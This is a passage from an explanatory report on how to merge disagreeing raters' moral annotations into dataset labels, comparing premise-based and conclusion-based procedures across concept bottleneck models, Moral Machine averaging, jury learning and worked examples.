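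Separate labels also lead to more accurate yes-or-no predictions if the model correctly describes how raters answer. In the logistic model that Cheng and colleagues analyze, the variance of the learned decision boundary then shrinks in proportion to 1/m with m raters per case, compared with 1/√m for majority labels. If the model describes raters incorrectly, majority labels can lead to better predictions, because extra raters keep improving the model trained on them but no longer help the model trained on separate labels much. Wei and colleagues recommend separate labels when raters are few or often mistaken, as in much moral annotation. However, both teams assume that raters make errors about a shared truth, so the results don't show how to treat raters with different moral views.

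### Models that derive the verdict from predicted features

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named features and then calculates its answer from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design on knee x-rays and bird photographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). For the x-rays, one part of the model predicts features such as bone spurs, and a second part uses them to grade the arthritis. A moral version would predict harm and missing consent, then use them to predict whether an act is labeled "wrong".

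This looks premise-based, but in Koh and colleagues' design the second part learns its connection rule from examples. They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent training teaches the second part from the recorded features and answers. In use, it receives predicted features instead.
- Sequential training finishes the first part, then teaches the second part from the first part's predictions.
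- Joint training adjusts both parts together to reduce the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the features. A smaller λ gives the features less weight.

All three can learn a bad rule if the team merges each column of its data separately. For the poems, the merged record lists harm, missing consent and the verdict "not wrong", so a model trained on it learns that harming someone without their consent is acceptable. A few such records may do little damage, but they can become the majority. In List's example with four equally likely patterns of answers, both features get a majority in a quarter of cases. In those cases, the majority verdict is "not wrong" 37.5 percent of the time with three raters and 86 percent of the time with 11. A second part that receives only yes-or-no features from panels of 11 would learn that harm without consent is usually not wrong, although every rater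 believes the opposite. The team can prevent this by writing the rule itself or by training the second part on each rater's own features and verdict.

Under sequential and joint training, the second part receives numerical scores for the features instead of yes-or-no values, so it can imitate the vote on verdicts. Suppose the scores match the shares of raters who accept each feature, and the model learns to output "wrong" only when the two shares add up to more than 1.5. More than half the raters must then accept both features, so whenever the model outputs "wrong", most raters' verdicts agree. The shares for the poems add up to 1.33, so the model outputs "not wrong", which is the conclusion-based result in this case even though the verdict is computed from the features.

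The scores may also contain information beyond the features they are named after. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) reports that independent training keeps the features closest to their human meaning but tends to predict the final answer less well. Sequential training leaks less information about the answer into the feature scores, because the first part never trains on the answer. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the standard design predicts each feature from an internal representation and calculates the answer from that same representation. A number labeled "harm" could therefore include other information that helps predict whether raters will call the act wrong.

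Koh and colleagues found little loss of accuracy on the x-rays. For the birds, the model had to choose among 200 species, and a standard model with no feature layer was wrong 17.5 percent of the time. Models with the layer were wrong 19.9 percent of the time with joint training, 24.0 percent with independent training and 24.3 percent with sequential training. The feature layer lets a user correct a feature and see the answer change. In a moral pipeline, an editor who finds evidence of consent could change that feature and check whether the model still labels the act "wrong".

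The researchers also took a vote across cases in their bird data before any training. Because the recorded features were noisy, they marked every crow as having black wings if more than half of the crows had black wings in the data. This makes sense for birds of one species. The moral equivalent would be to mark every act labeled "wrong" as harmful because most such acts are, but then the features that are supposed to justify the verdict would depend on it.

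### Models that predict features and verdict side by side

A multitask model predicts the features and the verdict separately from the same description. In Koh and colleagues' bird test, this design had the lowest error, 16.2 percent. But correcting a predicted feature doesn't change the verdict, because the verdict doesn't depend on it.

Such a model can reproduce the contradiction from the bottom row of the poems table. It learns probabilities of two-thirds for harm, two-thirds for missing consent and one-third for "wrong". A cut-off of one half turns these into harm, missing consent and "not wrong", which breaks the rule that all three raters accept. The probabilities are consistent, since one rater in three did accept both features, and the contradiction appears only when the team rounds each one separately.

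Some outputs are inconsistent even before rounding. If a model predicts that 90 percent of raters see harm and 80 percent think consent was missing, at least 70 percent must accept both. If it also predicts that 50 percent will answer "wrong", either the model has made an error or many raters don't follow the team's rule. A team can run this check on any case without collecting more labels.

Language models often give reasons and verdicts in this unconnected way. Machidon and colleagues had models fill in the same fields as the human raters, including a final label and, for some kinds of item, one or more principles. The format didn't require the label to follow from the principles, so the principles a model lists don't prove that its verdict is premise-based.

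### Averaging people's weights or counting their decisions

People can also agree on every feature of a case but disagree about how much each one matters. The Moral Machine website shows a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks visitors which of two groups the car should sacrifice. The site gives the number of people, their ages and whether they are crossing legally, so visitors disagree only about the rule.

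In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used about 18.3 million of these choices from 1.3 million people. They fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices, with 23 weights for features such as the number of children or dogs. They then averaged everyone's weights into one set in advance, because a car facing a dilemma has only a split second to decide. The system scores each option with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score.

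Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with one averaged model of this type, the highest-scoring option wins or ties under any voting rule that meets a few mild conditions. The vote therefore decides little, because the averaging has already removed people's disagreements.

Averaging people's weights can give a different answer from counting their decisions. Each score is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the scores. Suppose three people's scores for swerving, compared with staying on course, are +1, +1 and −5. Two of the three prefer to swerve, but the average score is −1, so the system stays on course.

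In the model that Noothigattu and colleagues fit, a person with a score of +1 chooses to swerve 84 percent of the time, and a person with a score of −5 almost never does. Large weights therefore show that a person's choices are predictable, and a score of −5 does not measure the strength of a moral conviction. The researchers had only about 14 choices per person, too few to estimate 23 weights reliably, and they acknowledge that this may not be enough for accurate individual models.

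Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a Borda count of rankings from the models of individual people. A Borda count gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. Across 3,000 test dilemmas per setting, the two methods chose the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little on Moral Machine dilemmas. The comparison doesn't test whether either method matches what the 1.3 million people would choose, because nobody asked them about the same dilemmas.

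Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group having the same weights. When the weights are averaged, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' views move apart. Under their formulas, a minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of disputed cases if the groups disagree on half of all pairs of options, and about 13 percent if they disagree on five-sixths. The same minority would win none in a direct majority vote on each case, so it does better under averaging as long as everyone is honest. If the groups can misreport their weights, the majority wins every dispute whenever the model has a stable outcome in which each group settles on one report.

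Lee, Kusbit and colleagues kept people's models separate in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated surplus food to organizations such as food pantries. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations built models of how they would choose a recipient, using factors such as travel time and local poverty. For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Most participants wanted some groups to count for more, so the charity's staff received 46 percent of the votes and donors 11 percent. The researchers did average the models' weights within each group, but only to show participants how the groups differed.

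The method is conclusion-based in that each model produces its own ranking before the rankings are merged, but the result can differ from a simple majority vote. If three people rank A first, B second and C third, and two rank B first, C second and A third, A gets six points and B gets seven, so B wins even though three of the five people prefer A.

One participant objected to using case-by-case judgments even to describe his own views. He had built one model by choosing between pairs of recipients and another by scoring each factor. The first predicted 90 percent of his later choices and the second only 76 percent. He still chose the second, because he thought a policy should rest on principles and not on separate decisions.

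In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) also train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment, and merge the verdicts afterward. They point out that training on unmerged labels can still favor the largest group's opinion. The user specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system repeatedly fills it with matching raters from the dataset. For each jury, the system takes the majority vote on yes-or-no verdicts or the average of numerical ratings. The final result is the median across juries.

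The test used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Eighteen moderators chose juries, which changed 14 percent of the classifications. All of these changes come from who sits on the jury, since the jurors still give only verdicts. A model that also predicted each juror's answers on the features would make it possible to compute both the premise-based and conclusion-based labels for comments that nobody has rated.

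Voting and averaging can give different results here too. If seven jurors rate a comment 0 and five rate it 4, the average is about 1.7. Gordon and colleagues count a rating of 1 or more as toxic when they measure disagreement. By that standard, the comment is toxic if the ratings are averaged but not toxic by majority vote.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses both kinds of merging. It fits one set of 24 weights to all the Moral Machine choices from each country and then treats the country as a single voter. In one setting, a country approves the 20, 30 or 40 percent of possible policies that score highest under its weights. People within a country therefore have no separate votes, and a country with few participants counts as much as one with many.

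### Training on principles compared with training on verdicts

A direct test would train one model on people's judgments of moral principles and another on their overall verdicts about the same cases. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison. The closest evidence comes from Balagopalan and colleagues, who found that models trained on verdicts derived from features predicted too many violations. Their study used simple codes, and different people labeled the features and gave the overall verdicts.

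*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) covers part of the problem. It builds principle-level labels from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of Reddit questions and chatbot replies. It starts with 2,325 questions that each have at least two different replies. For each moral foundation, an annotation counts as +1 if the reply agrees with a moral rule linked to that foundation, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 if the foundation is irrelevant or the reply takes no side. The researchers add up three annotations and rescale the total to between 0 and 1.

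Unlike a majority vote, this sum is positive when one rater gives +1 and two give zero, even if those two thought the foundation irrelevant. One +1, one −1 and one zero give the same total as three zeros, so a dispute and a lack of interest get the same label. The labels also cover only the foundations, with no connection rule and no overall verdict to compare them with, so they can't show which kind of training works better.

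*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that is meant to eventually learn its moral obligations from human feedback. For now, a module with fixed rules stands in for the human judge, so there are no disagreements between raters to merge. Munir and colleagues started from people's disagreements and derived verdicts from features, but they did not train a model on the resulting labels.

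## Choosing a procedure and applying it to a batch of cases

A team that merges its raters' answers, or trains a model to do so, should first decide what would make a label correct. The team might want to report what a community thinks of an act, find out whether the act is wrong, or reach a judgment that people can examine and dispute. The correct label for a split case can depend on the aim.

### Reporting what a community thinks

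If the team wants to record a community's opinion, the conclusion-based procedure is the natural choice, because the majority verdict is what the team is trying to measure. The main remaining problem is sampling error. Suppose 60 percent of the adults in a town would call an act wrong. Five adults picked at random will produce a majority for "wrong" 68 percent of the time, while 101 will do so about 98 percent of the time. Condorcet's formula gives these figures, with 0.6 here as a share of the population rather than each person's competence.

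The premise-based label can be very different from what most people think. If 60 percent of the town accept each of two required features, independently, only 36 percent think the act is wrong, but a large panel voting on each feature separately will almost certainly label it "wrong". A team with this aim should also ask people for their verdict directly instead of deriving it from their feature answers, because the rules people use to reach a verdict are part of their opinion.

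Adding raters reduces sampling error only if they come from the right community. Qing, Endriss and colleagues warn in *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation* that biases among the recruited annotators can distort the result. Their study concerned language labeling, where they think there may be no true category and a collective annotation may be the closest anyone can get to the community's view. Some people would say the same of moral labels.

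### Looking for a correct answer

The accuracy results apply only if an act can be wrong whatever the raters think of it. One argument for this view is that people treat moral questions as having answers. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Tracking Truth in Complex Social Decisions*, observe that voters who think the majority was wrong can appeal to the group's goals and not just to their own interests. Past majorities accepted slavery, and few people today would say that this made it right at the time.

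On the other side, J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that moral disagreement is better explained by different ways of life than by faulty perceptions of a shared truth. Measuring how often raters are right also poses a practical difficulty, because it requires an answer key that someone has to write using their own moral judgment.

A team can avoid much of this dispute by treating its connection rule as a policy. Whether the flatmate gave permission to read her poems has an answer even if there are no moral truths. Harm is less clear-cut, but the team can define it. The accuracy results then show how often a label is correct under the rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. If only the verdict has to be right, the better procedure depends on the raters, the cases and the size of the panel. If every feature has to be right as well, Hartmann and Sprenger's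 theorem favors the premise-based procedure.

### Labels that people can challenge

A platform that uses its labels to remove posts has to answer to the people who wrote those posts. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, gives the best-known argument for voting on reasons in such situations. He starts from the idea that free people are not subject to anyone's arbitrary interference. Governments have to interfere in people's lives, so citizens need a way to contest government decisions. They must be able to learn the reasons for a decision and argue that a reason is unsound or doesn't support the decision.

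Pettit thinks this requires a group to be "conversable", meaning that others can take its stated reasons at face value and hold it to them. He compares a group to a man whose different selves vote on buying a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. His ecological self wants no car but considers a Volvo the best kind. His social self wants a car, specifically a Volvo. If the selves vote on the purchase, he won't buy the Volvo. But if someone asks for his majority views, he will say that he should have a car and that a Volvo is the best one, so there would be no point in reasoning with him.

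A moderation team would be in the same position if its policy banned vulgar comments aimed at someone, most moderators found a comment vulgar, most found it aimed at someone, and yet the comment stayed up.

Pettit gives two reasons why critics can't always question a group's members instead of the group, as they can with judges who each publish an opinion. A group continues when its members change, and it often has too many members for anyone to question each of them. Both points apply to labeling, where raters leave when the job is finished and the team has to defend the labels.

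Pettit also argues that the conclusion-based result depends not only on how many people accept each premise but also on how far those majorities overlap, and the overlap isn't a reason. A critic can't dispute an overlap the way they can dispute whether there was harm, so he would give it no influence. This part of his argument doesn't apply to a team measuring public opinion, because the overlap determines how many people think the act is wrong.

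Pettit's argument has an awkward consequence in a case he takes from Kornhauser and Sager. A court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the third finds neither. Neither fault gets a majority, so the premise-based procedure denies the retrial, although two of the three judges think the defendant should have one.

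Pettit agrees that this would be the wrong result and suggests several ways to avoid it. The judges could revise one of the votes on the premises, vote on the single question of whether either fault occurred, or dismiss a fault only if they reject it unanimously. A labeling team could use any of these methods for an "any one suffices" rule. But the team should choose one before seeing the votes, because choosing afterward would often let it get the label it wanted.

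Voting on premises may also make people more careful. Pettit notes that someone who votes only on a conclusion can hide a prejudice, or stop thinking after finding one premise that settles the matter. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open whether the premise-based procedure becomes more accurate, relative to the conclusion-based one, when voters ignore the official criteria or add private ones.

Pettit's argument works best for groups that have agreed on which considerations count. His examples include promotion committees and public bodies with a specific brief, and he accepts that a large electorate will rarely reach such agreement. He also assumes that people discuss a question before they vote, which online raters seldom do. His argument therefore supports premise-based labels well under a written moderation policy, but much less well for everyday dilemmas, where the raters never agreed to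 the team's rule.

### What people prefer

If most people clearly preferred one procedure, a team would have a reason to use it. Bonnefon (2007), in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people about a seven-member committee deciding whether an employee should move to a new job. In one version, the job required someone young and trilingual. Four members thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Participants rated the two procedures on a five-point scale with one procedure at each end.

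| The job | The two requirements | Preferred voting on each requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants it | often go together | 35% |
| Nobody wants it | seldom go together | 42% |
| Much coveted | often go together | 50% |
| Much coveted | seldom go together | 52% |

The other participants either preferred a single vote or had no preference. Voting on each requirement gives the employee the job, so it was more popular when the job was attractive. Bonnefon also expected it to be more popular when few candidates could meet both requirements, because people might settle for a candidate who won a majority on each one. Both effects were small. The best predictor of preference was which procedure participants found simpler, and on average they found the single vote simpler.

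In the first experiment in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), 260 people judged two versions of one problem. They first saw a table of seven experts' opinions of an employee. Four experts called him competent and four called him motivated, but only two called him both. When asked whether he was "competent and motivated", 61 percent of people chose the premise-based answer, which was yes. When they later saw the same table with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated", 45 percent chose the premise-based answer.

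The second experiment gave 244 other people an "or" question. Three experts accepted each description and five accepted at least one. The conclusion-based answer was chosen by 57 percent of people when the words were positive and 44 percent when they were negative. In all four versions, between 55 and 61 percent chose whichever answer was kinder to the employee. Everyone saw the positive version first, so order could have contributed to the difference.

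These results suggest that many people would accept a label because it is the more lenient one in a split case. That is the conclusion-based label under an "all required" rule for wrongness and the premise-based label under an "any one suffices" rule, so the results don't favor either procedure overall. Someone with an unpopular opinion may have a further reason to prefer a single vote, since they don't have to give their reasons. On the other hand, Bonnefon cites experiments by Kameda in which people who had lost a vote accepted the result more readily if the group had discussed the elements of the question separately.

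### Using the size of each majority

The ordinary premise-based procedure ignores the size of each majority, while the "sophisticated" variant in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decision* takes it into account. One way to build a rule that uses majority size is to turn each vote into a probability.

This extends the earlier formula for three raters. With p for competence and q for the share of cases that have the feature, as before, let d be the number of "yes" votes minus the number of "no" votes. If raters make independent errors, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the feature is present by p/(1 − p), and each "no" divides them by the same amount. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the vote are

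$$\frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{d}$$

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, a feature is 70 percent likely to be present if annotators vote three to two that it is, 93 percent likely if they vote four to one, and 99 percent likely if all five agree. If the two features are independent, the probability that both are present is the product of their probabilities.

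If both features have three-to-two majorities, the probability that the act is wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the premise-based label "wrong" is slightly more likely to be incorrect than correct. If one majority is four-to-one and the other three-to-two, the probability is 0.927 × 0.7, or about 0.65, which supports the premise-based label. With five raters and two required features, every split case has one of these two patterns, because two four-to-one majorities share at least three raters, enough for a majority verdict of "wrong".

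In this model, the count of "wrong" verdicts adds no information once the team knows the vote on each feature. A case can also be doubtful even when the two procedures agree. If the same three raters accept both features, both procedures label the act "wrong", but the probability that it is wrong is only 0.49.

The next table compares the procedures for five raters with p = 0.7. The probability rule labels an act "wrong" when the probability is above one half.

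| Each feature present in | Premise-based | Conclusion-based | Probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 85.0% correct | 83.6% correct | 85.1% correct |
| 30% of cases | 90.3% correct | 92.3% correct | 92.8% correct |

The probability rule hardly improves on the premise-based procedure when features are common, but does better when they are rarer. In the rarer case, though, labeling every act "not wrong" would already be right 91 percent of the time. The probabilities may be more useful for finding weak labels than for changing them.

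The team can also move the cutoff if one kind of error is worse than the other. Hartmann and colleagues assigned 1 to a correct verdict, 0 to a missed wrong act and a negative value u to a false "wrong". On this scale, calling an act wrong has the higher expected value if the probability that it is wrong exceeds (1 − u)/(2 − u). The cutoff is 0.6 for u = −0.5 and 0.667 for u = −1, so an act with a probability of 0.65 gets the label "wrong" with the first value and "not wrong" with the second.

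A team can estimate p and q without an answer key. Two independent raters agree on a feature with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.58 when p is 0.7. The share of "yes" answers is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), which is 0.42 when p is 0.7 and q is 0.3. Shared mistakes distort both estimates and make the probabilities too extreme. If three of the four "yes" votes in a four-to-one majority come from raters misled by the same phrase, the vote is closer to two against one, and the feature is 70 percent likely to be present rather than 93 percent.

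### Counting the verdict as well

The distance-based rules described earlier choose the consistent set of answers closest to the average of the raters' answers. The version that gives the verdict the same weight as one feature has a simple test. Hartmann and colleagues show that, with N raters, it labels an act "wrong" if and only if

$$a+c>N\quad\text{and}\quad b+c>N$$

where a and b are the numbers of raters who accept each feature and c is the number who accept both. Any act that the conclusion-based procedure labels "wrong" gets the same label from this rule, and any act that this rule labels "wrong" gets the same label from the premise-based procedure. If more than two-thirds of the raters accept each feature, more than one-third accept both, so the act passes the test.

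In a split case with three or five raters, the rule always gives the conclusion-based label, because a + c and b + c never both exceed N. The smallest panel in which it can give the premise-based label has seven raters, with five accepting each feature and three accepting both. Hartmann and colleagues add that with many features the rule behaves more like the conclusion-based procedure, because so few raters accept all of them.

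Requiring larger majorities can also prevent contradictions, as in Dietrich's method. If every answer, including "not wrong", needs more than two-thirds of the votes, then harm, missing consent and "not wrong" can't all pass. With five raters, every answer needs four votes, and many questions will stay open. Sekiguchi, in *Procedural preferences between majority and supermajority rules in judgment aggregation*, asked members of a survey panel to evaluate such a rule alongside the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Respondents were more likely to favor the supermajority rule when its outcome differed from those of both other procedures.

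Dietrich and List explain that when a feature has more than two grades, such as "no harm", "mild harm" and "serious harm", the result depends on the choice of distance. Minimizing the total distance to the raters' values gives the median, and minimizing the total squared distance gives the average. An average of "mild" and "serious" has no meaning until someone assigns numbers to the grades, and different numbers can lead to different labels. The median can be found from the order of the grades alone, and it is the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low.

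### Giving some raters more weight

When raters differ in skill, a "yes" from a rater with competence p multiplies the odds by that rater's own p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each rater's vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). One rater who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five who are right 60 percent of the time, because the first multiplies the odds by 9 and the five together multiply them by only 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

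Qing and colleagues derived the same weights and estimated each rater's accuracy from how often they agreed with the most common answer. They tested the method on three language tasks with expert answer keys. On the first, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, simple majority voting matched the key on 85.6 percent of 800 items and weighted voting on 93.3 percent. On the other two tasks, the gains were about one percentage point.

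Part of the large gain over simple voting arose because the researchers counted ties as errors. Each of the 800 items had ten raters, and simple voting produced 65 ties. Breaking them at random would have raised its accuracy to nearly 90 percent. An odd number of raters would avoid the problem with less effort.

The researchers also tried correcting for raters who overuse a category. One version weights each vote by 1 plus the category's share of everyone's answers, minus its share of that rater's answers. If a rater says "wrong" in 50 percent of cases and raters in general do so in 20 percent, that rater's "wrong" votes each count as 0.7 of a vote. Such corrections did slightly better than accuracy weights on two of the tasks.

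Weighting raters by agreement is risky for moral labels because it assumes that people who often disagree with the majority are less accurate, when they may come from a group with different values. A team that wants to report a community's opinion shouldn't use these weights, because they give some members less of a say for holding unusual views. A team that is looking for correct answers would do better to test its raters on clear factual questions and estimate a separate weight for each feature, since a rater can be good at noticing harm but bad at noticing whether anyone gave permission.

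### Raters who answer only some of the questions

Long questionnaires tire people, so a team may ask each rater about only one feature. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, by Terzopoulou and Endriss, studies verdicts that require two features and assumes that people are more accurate when they judge only one of them. Their rule takes a weighted vote on each feature and then derives the verdict. The weights are the same logarithms as before, calculated with a higher competence for people who judged one feature than for people who judged both.

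Suppose one rater looks only at consent and finds it missing, while two others judge both features and think consent was present. If the first rater is right 80 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, the first rater's odds of 4 exceed the others' combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so consent is judged missing. If the others are right 70 percent of the time, their combined odds are about 5.4, so consent is judged present.

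Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that this rule gives the most accurate verdicts when each feature is present in half of cases. However, the proof multiplies the chances of being right about each feature, so it doesn't cover rules that consider both majorities together. With five raters and p = 0.7, the probability rule labels a case "not wrong" when raters vote three to two that each feature is present, and its verdicts are very slightly more accurate than this rule's.

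Dividing the questions among raters is worthwhile only if it makes them noticeably more accurate. If six raters each judge both features with a competence of 0.7, and a coin toss settles ties, the group is right about a given feature 83.7 percent of the time. If three of them judge harm and the other three judge consent, they need a competence of about 0.744 to do as well. As with the corpus of news articles, the team also cannot compute a conclusion-based label from divided answers, so a team that wants one is better off paying for complete answers.

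Terzopoulou and Endriss also ask when raters have a reason to answer honestly if everyone else does. Under this rule, raters who want the group to be right always have one. Raters who want to agree with the group have one if they know nothing about the others' answers, but not if they can see them. Raters who want the group to share their own opinion may gain by skipping a question if they can choose which ones to answer. The team should therefore assign the questions itself and hide raters' answers from one another.

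### A batch of four cases

Suppose five raters judge each of the following cases, and an act is wrong if and only if it caused harm and consent was missing.

1. A man posts his ex-wife's medical letter online.
2. A tattooist hurts a customer who asked for a large tattoo across his ribs.
3. A woman plays a recording of her friend's singing at a birthday party. The friend had sent it to her as a joke.
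4. A student posts a picture of her roommate asleep in the library. The roommate had once told her to post whatever she liked.

For case 3, one rater accepts both features, two accept only harm and two accept only missing consent. For case 4, two raters accept both, two accept only harm and one accepts only missing consent. The last two columns use p = 0.7.

| Case | Harm, yes–no | Consent missing, yes–no | "Wrong" verdicts | Premise-based label | Conclusion-based label | Probability of "wrong" if q = 0.5 | Probability of "wrong" if q = 0.3 |
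|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Letter | 5–0 | 4–1 | 4 of 5 | wrong | wrong | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 2. Tattoo | 4–1 | 0–5 | 0 of 5 | not wrong | not wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3. Recording | 3–2 | 3–2 | 1 of 5 | wrong | not wrong | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 4. Picture | 4–1 | 3–2 | 2 of 5 | wrong | not wrong | 0.65 | 0.42 |

A team reporting opinion would label both the recording and the picture "not wrong". A team that has to defend its decisions under a published policy would label both "wrong" and give harm and missing consent as its reasons. A team trying to apply the rule correctly would label the recording "not wrong", though with q = 0.5 the chance that this label is correct is close to 50%. Its label for the picture would depend on how common the features are in its data.

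The picture's label also depends on the raters' competence. With q = 0.5, "wrong" is the more probable label for the picture if competence is above about 0.618, and for the recording if it is above about 0.707. With a competence of 0.6 and q = 0.3, the letter's probability of being wrong falls to 0.45, even though four of the five raters condemned it. A team that publishes such probabilities should calculate them for several plausible values of p and q.

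### What to review and what to publish

The recording and the picture need review, as would any case whose more probable label changes within the plausible range of p and q. A reviewer should first reread the description. If it leaves unclear whether the roommate gave her permission last week or three years ago, adding that detail will probably help more than adding raters.

If the description is clear, the team can buy more answers to the question that is most in doubt, which for the picture is consent. Suppose two more raters with a competence of 0.7 answer it, and q is 0.5. There is a 37 percent chance that both will say consent was missing, which would raise the probability of "wrong" from 0.65 to 0.86. There is a 21 percent chance that both will say it was present, which would lower the probability to 0.28. In the remaining 42 percent of cases they disagree, and the probability stays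 at 0.65. The recording would need more answers on both features.

Adding more raters can't settle every disagreement. Raters may all agree that a friend sent a recording as a joke and still disagree about whether that counts as consent to play it at a party. The team then has to define consent more precisely and collect new answers, or accept that the case is contested.

The release should include every rater's answers on both features and every direct verdict, under anonymous IDs that stay the same across cases. It should also include the exact wording of the questions and the connection rule, so that users can recompute both labels, try a different rule, or check whether one group of raters is repeatedly outvoted. The team should choose the official label, and decide what it is supposed to represent, before seeing the answers. It should then publish both labels, mark the cases where they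 differ, and state which label is official and what it is supposed to represent.

Split cases should stay in the dataset, but a benchmark shouldn't score them like the others. If a language model labels the picture "not wrong", its answer matches three of the five raters' verdicts. The answer "wrong" fits the majority judgments on both harm and consent. Counting either answer as a mistake would mostly measure whether the model's developers and the dataset's creators chose the same procedure. The team could report accuracy on the clear cases and, separately, how often the model's answers match each procedure's result on the split ones.
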